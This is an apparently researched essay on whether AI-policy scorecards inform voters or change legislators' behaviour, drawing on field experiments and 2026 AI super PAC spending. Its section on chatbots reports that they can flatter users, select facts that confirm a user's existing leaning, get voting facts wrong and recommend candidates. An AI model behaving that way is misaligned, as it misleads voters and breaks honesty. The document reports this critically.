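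AI policy also divides voters more than the subjects of these trials did. Nearly all voters prefer a legislator who attends meetings and doesn't steal, but they disagree about whether Congress should override state AI laws. The same fact about a candidate will therefore please some readers and displease others. These reactions could cancel out, so even a scorecard that influenced many people could leave the election result unchanged.

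### Asking a chatbot

Some voters now ask a chatbot about candidates instead of looking for a scorecard. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults said they use chatbots, and about 42% of those users said they use them to search for information. Several voters told NPR that they used chatbots to make tables comparing candidates, or to learn about minor races with little news coverage. Most advocacy groups have no scorecards for minor races.

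One of these voters, Adam Johnson of West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. It offered to compare candidates by criteria he chose, rather like a scorecard with a personal rubric. When Johnson asked about immigration, it summarised Senator Shelley Moore Capito's record but found less about her challenger, Rachel Fetty Anderson. It told him that it had avoided attributing standard Democratic positions to Fetty Anderson without evidence.

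A chatbot can also make people more certain without informing them. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot may pick facts that support the way a user already leans. Johnson himself called ChatGPT "a people pleaser". Shortly before the midterms, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported that chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong and recommending candidates. These reports don't show how many votes chatbots changed.

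Chatbots that search the web may repeat a scorecard's grades to voters. If the page lists only "Smith: A", the chatbot may not explain what the group wants, and the voter may assume that the group shares their views. A group can make this less likely by writing each entry as a complete sentence that includes the group's aim, the evidence and the date. A chatbot may still omit some of this, so the group should ask the main chatbots about a few candidates and check the answers.

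### Writing an entry for voters

A typical scorecard entry might read:

> AI Progress Voters gives Smith an A.

The group is imaginary, and its name would suit either side of the argument. A more useful entry would be:

> We want states to be free to pass strict AI laws. In March 2027 Smith voted against a bill to override those laws. Smith's opponent, Jones, says Congress should override them.

A voter who disagrees with the group can now see that Jones is the better choice. Survey experiments provide good evidence for describing the vote itself in the entry, and some evidence for stating the group's aim next to the grade. The evidence for including the opponent comes mainly from Delhi, where voters compared candidates on education and wealth, not on policy. A charity would have to leave Jones out for tax reasons.

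A group can test such an entry before the election at little cost by showing each version to a random half of a sample of voters and asking which candidate is closer to their own view on state AI laws. With about 1,600 people per version, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in correct answers. The group should report results separately for people who agree and disagree with it, because the grade-only version is most likely to mislead those who disagree. Separate results require a larger sample.

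## Whether scorecards change what politicians do

A scorecard that few voters see can still work if politicians fear it. Researchers in Uganda, Vietnam and the United States have run field experiments on whether publicity, or the threat of it, changes how politicians behave. They mostly measured effort and accuracy, such as how often a legislator speaks or makes a doubtful claim. People who publish AI scorecards want politicians to change position on AI, which is harder because a senator who does so may lose allies and donors.

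### Two scorecards in Uganda

In *Policing Politicians*, Humphreys and Weinstein (2012) describe a scorecard they developed with the Africa Leadership Institute, a Ugandan organisation, during the parliament of 2006 to 2011. It graded all 319 elected members of parliament (MPs) on their work in plenary sessions, committees and constituencies, using attendance books, transcripts and constituency visits. MPs had plenty of room to improve, since on average they attended 23 of 87 sittings, and 40 of them never spoke.

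In December 2007 the institute told all MPs that it had chosen 147 of them by lot and would present their grades to their constituents. The workshops drew about 120 people on average, and at each one staff gave out 1,500 copies of a local-language version of the scorecard. These 147 MPs did not improve more than the rest, though they should have if MPs feared defending a bad grade at home. In 2010 they ranked about 5 percentile points lower than other MPs on plenary work, 2 points lower on committee work and 1 point higher on constituency work. Chance could explain all three differences.

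*The Adverse Effects of Sunshine* (Malesky, Schuler and Tran, 2012) cites a pilot analysis of the same project in which the selected MPs were 50% more likely to take part in later sessions. That effect was gone by the end of the parliament, so a group that sees politicians react to its first scorecard shouldn't assume the reaction will last.

The experiment can't show whether the scorecard affected MPs as a whole, because the institute graded them all and newspapers put the results on their front pages. Attendance rose after the first edition, and the BBC reported the rise alongside the scorecard. But the rise was small and brief, and attendance fell after the second edition.

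Some MPs also told local officials not to cooperate or sent the police to stop a workshop. Partly as a result, only 89 of the 108 workshops planned for constituency MPs took place. People in the selected constituencies were more likely to have heard of the scorecard, but they generally knew no more about their own MP's performance, so an MP who expected this had little to fear from a bad grade.

*Information Dissemination, Competitive Pressure, and Politician Performance between Elections* (Grossman and Michelitch, 2018) reports better results in local government. It covers 408 councillors in 20 districts, whom another Ugandan organisation, ACODE, graded every year from 0 to 100. ACODE had consulted officials about the method and trained councillors in their duties, and 94% of the politicians wanted the scorecard extended nationwide.

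ACODE also held nearly 700 community meetings in 2013 and 2014, covering a randomly chosen half of the councillors. Its staff explained councillors' duties and how the local councillors compared with others in the district. ACODE invited the councillors too, so they knew what their voters had heard.

Across all councillors, the meetings raised an index of performance by only 0.04 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero, but in competitive seats they raised it by 0.17. On ACODE's scale, the gain in competitive seats was also 0.17 standard deviations, or roughly 3 points out of 100. The study defined competitive seats broadly, as the half where the councillor had won by less than about 22 percentage points. These seats also differed from safe ones in other ways, such as having fewer councillors from the ruling party. Grossman and Michelitch adjusted for the differences they could measure,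 but they could not assign competition at random.

The effect appeared years before the next election. It faded in the last edition of the scorecard, which ACODE presented only to officials and politicians. A group that wants to influence Congress might therefore have more influence if it publishes early in the term and tells members that their voters will see the grades. In safe seats, the pressure would have to come from a primary.

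### Publicity under one-party rule

Voters in Vietnam have little power to remove a legislator. In 2010 the online newspaper VietnamNet created web pages for 144 randomly chosen delegates to the National Assembly. Each page had transcripts and a scorecard counting the delegate's speeches, questions to ministers and criticisms of policy. Malesky and colleagues found that, on average, these delegates behaved no differently from 318 others without pages.

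In the two largest cities, however, where there were about 8 internet subscriptions for every 100 residents, a page led delegates to ask one fewer question and cut the share of critical questions by 12 percentage points. But where internet use was high, delegates with pages spoke more often in debates on bills, which were less likely to touch on sensitive subjects. They were also less likely to return to the assembly in 2011, mainly because officials did not renominate them or placed them in harder districts.

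In the World Bank paper *Sunshine works*, Anderson (2013) interprets the same data differently. For the conditions that more than 80% of delegates faced, the predicted effect of publicity is positive but not statistically significant. Anderson also notes that the two groups differed before the experiment began. Internet access was also not random, so the evidence that publicity silenced delegates is fairly weak.

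The worry still applies to politicians who depend on their party's leaders more than on voters. An A from an AI safety group could hurt a Republican who quietly supports binding AI rules more than it helps, by revealing that support to a president who has called the dangers a hoax. The Republican might then say less about the rules.

### Warning letters to American legislators

The American experiment, on fact-checking, is described in *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2014). Before the November 2012 election, the researchers divided 1,169 state legislators in nine states into three groups. One group received three letters warning that PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, was active in their state and that a bad rating could damage their reputation and their chances of re-election. Another received letters saying only that researchers were studying the accuracy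 of politicians' statements. The third group received no letters.

By election day, PolitiFact or the press had challenged the accuracy of statements by 5 of the legislators who got the warning (1.3%) and 22 of those who didn't (2.8%). The warned legislators received as much coverage as the others, so they had not simply stopped speaking publicly, though they may have made fewer specific claims.

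The warning appears to have halved the problem, but the result rests on 27 cases. If the letters had no effect, chance would produce a reduction this large about 2.8% of the time. Nyhan and Reifler tested only for a reduction. Counting equally large increases as well would double the figure to 5.6%, just above the usual 5% limit. Reason's *Does Correcting Politicians Make Them More Truthful?* adds that the letters threatened criticism but didn't correct anyone, and that a real correction might make politicians more stubborn.

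A small AI group could copy this method cheaply by writing to legislators at the start of a session with its criteria and a promise to check their records. The letter should be polite, because the threat probably annoyed some of the warned legislators. Only 21% of them sent back an acknowledgement card, compared with 34% of those who got the neutral letter.

### Key votes, and why high scores don't prove influence

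When a group announces that it will score a coming vote, it is also warning legislators. The evidence that these warnings change votes is mostly anecdotal. In June 2012 the NRA said it would score a House vote on holding Attorney General Eric Holder in contempt of Congress, and 17 Democrats voted with the Republicans. Many of the 17 represented districts with a lot of gun owners and might have voted that way anyway. In December 2013 Heritage Action told House Republicans that it would count a vote for a bipartisan budget deal against them, but 169 voted for the deal and 62 voted against it.

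Members with high scores vote the way the scoring group wants almost by definition, since the scores are calculated from votes. Past scores will also closely match a new vote if both reflect what a member already believes or what the member's constituents want. The agreement that groups like to point out therefore doesn't show that scorecards change votes.

Suppose a group announces a key vote in a chamber of 100 members, where 60 already plan to vote its way, 35 plan to vote against it, and 5 are undecided. Without the announcement, 2 of the undecided members would vote the group's way, for a total of 62. If the announcement persuades all 5, the total is 65. In both cases, nearly everyone with a high past score votes the group's way and nearly everyone with a low one votes against it. The announcement gains the group 3 votes, but no one can tell from the roll call which 3, or whether it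 gained any. The same problem affects the letters LCV sends before a vote, because most Democrats who vote LCV's way would have done so without a letter.

A group could measure its influence by randomly choosing which members to warn that a vote will be scored. It would have to warn them privately, since a public announcement reaches everyone. This would reveal little in Congress, where a test on 60 undecided members, half of them warned, could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 36 percentage points between warned and unwarned members. A test on 800 state legislators could detect a difference of about 10 points.

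### Money as the threat behind a rating

A bad grade does a politician little harm unless somebody acts on it. Voters rarely do, so the more credible threat is a donor who uses the grade, or the record behind it, to choose whom to attack. White thinks much of the crypto super PACs' leverage in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them. When Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost in 2024, the super PAC Fairshake announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate". Such a claim can frighten other senators whether or not it is true. Brown won in 2026 even though the industry spent $64 million to keep him from returning.

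Fairshake also said that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. Like a high correlation between scores and votes, this mostly reflects selection, because Fairshake picked candidates who were already likely to win. By White's count, it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

The AI networks behaved similarly. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million and had just over $20 million left after the election, according to Stan. AI super PACs spent $79 million in all, most of it on primaries. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), found that by late October the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, while only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

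Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Before the election, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

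Money given to a safe candidate may earn gratitude, but it doesn't threaten anyone. It is also hard to judge from the November results whether threats worked, because the results don't show which politicians gave in beforehand. Graham's defeat suggests that an opponent can use the industry's support against a candidate, though many Republicans lost that night for other reasons.

A scorecard can show voters outside spending beside each candidate's grade, but the spending list may be incomplete. Bot Mutiny reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, a practice that a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules. Public First Action could also have used the answers to its questionnaire to direct money without publishing a grade.

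### Bores and Lasher

The most expensive attempt to punish a politician over AI took place in Manhattan in June 2026, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. State Assembly member Alex Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on safety at large AI developers. His opponent Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, had backed the act and also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores but did not attack Lasher. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores. Lasher won, and Bores came second.

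Sledge puts spending on Bores at $21.3 million, slightly less than the sum of Stan's two figures. Even this lower total is 42% of what the two networks spent on all primaries by late October.

A scorecard limited to sitting members of Congress would have covered neither Bores nor Lasher. One based on positions would probably have given them similar marks. A voter who saw the attacks on Bores could easily have concluded that Lasher was the industry's candidate. With similar marks in front of them, voters who wanted AI rules could have chosen between the two on housing, experience or anything else.

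A scorecard that rewards sponsors more than supporters would have put Bores ahead. This is reasonable if it measures who is likely to write AI laws, but misleading if readers take it to mean that Lasher opposed them. A short entry could have avoided the confusion:

| | Bores | Lasher |
|---|---|---|
| Position on the RAISE Act | Supports | Supports |
| Work on the act | Co-wrote it | Backed it |
| Leading the Future's spending against the candidate | More than $8.1 million | None |

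Other legislators could learn opposite lessons from this race. One is that writing an AI law attracts millions of dollars in attacks, while voting for it does not. If legislators believe this, fewer will sponsor such laws, and a scorecard that counts only votes will give them no reason to. The other lesson is that supporting AI safety doesn't hurt a candidate, since the top two candidates both did. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". The result doesn't establish which lesson is right, because Bores's defenders outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one, and voters may have preferred Lasher for reasons unrelated to AI.

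### Working for points

Politicians who care about a score may look for the easiest way to raise it. Speaking on the BBC, Ghana's trade minister, Joseph Baidoe-Ansah, raised this objection to the Ugandan scorecard. He said an MP whose village has no running water could lobby officials about it, or could "just sit in parliament and then please the scoreboard".

Humphreys and Weinstein found weak evidence of such harm. In constituencies chosen for workshops, about 52% of households had piped or borehole water, compared with 60% elsewhere, but five of the seven measures of public services showed no clear difference. MPs from the chosen constituencies had not raised their scores, so it is hard to see how trying to score well could have caused the gap in water access.

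Grossman and Michelitch tested for the problem directly. They gave councillors two weeks to help primary schools apply for a grant of about $100, a task that earned no points on the scorecard. In competitive seats, councillors whose voters had seen the grades helped an average of 2.1 schools, compared with 1.4 for those whose voters had not. This suggests the scorecard made the first group work harder in general, although the result is only borderline significant. These councillors also spread their constituency's budget over more projects, presumably to please more voters, but did not secure a larger budget.

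The closest parallel to AI scorecards is the Vietnamese delegates' apparent switch from critical questions to safer speeches. An American legislator can similarly collect points by cosponsoring bills that leaders will never schedule for a vote. Suppose a group gives 1 point for each cosponsorship and 4 for getting an amendment through committee. A member who signs six AI bills in an afternoon scores 6, while a colleague who spends months on one amendment about audits scores 4. If the group caps the total from cosponsorships at 2 points, the colleague leads 4 to 2.

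Congressional staff can also use a published rubric to see what a bill must contain to earn marks. A bill that required an independent, published audit only once every ten years, with no penalty for skipping it, would earn full marks on the audit criterion. The group can prevent this by requiring a deadline and a penalty, if it adds the rule before anyone introduces the bill. It can also give credit only once per subject, so a sponsor gains nothing by splitting one bill into five. Even bills written for show can be useful, since they give colleagues a text to improve.

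### When one party gets the high grades

AI safety had prominent supporters in both parties in 2026, and both super PAC networks ran a separate arm for each party. A scorecard that gives nearly all its A's to Democrats could weaken Republican support. Republican voters might start to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, and a primary challenger could attack an incumbent for getting an A. Other Republicans would then avoid the subject, making the next scorecard even more one-sided.

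This is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it. The wide gap between the parties' LCV scores doesn't prove it either, because the parties have many other reasons to disagree about the environment. Charnock's history of the early rating groups also leaves the question open.

The obvious reply is that voters need to know when the parties really differ. Suppose that 60% of House Democrats and 20% of House Republicans support binding standards for frontier AI. A group that adjusted its criteria until the party averages matched would have to give credit to Republicans who oppose such standards, or take it away from Democrats who support them. In most districts, this would hide the difference that matters most in the general election.

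This reply seems right about the grades, but it doesn't settle how a group should present them. The group should first check that the gap comes from differences over AI and not from a vote like the one on the 2025 budget bill. It can then publish the true marks without leading with the party averages, and list the 41 Republicans by name. They and the 138 Democrats have 179 votes, 39 short of a majority in the House. A group that wants to pass a law needs to find those 39 votes among the members of both parties it gave low marks.
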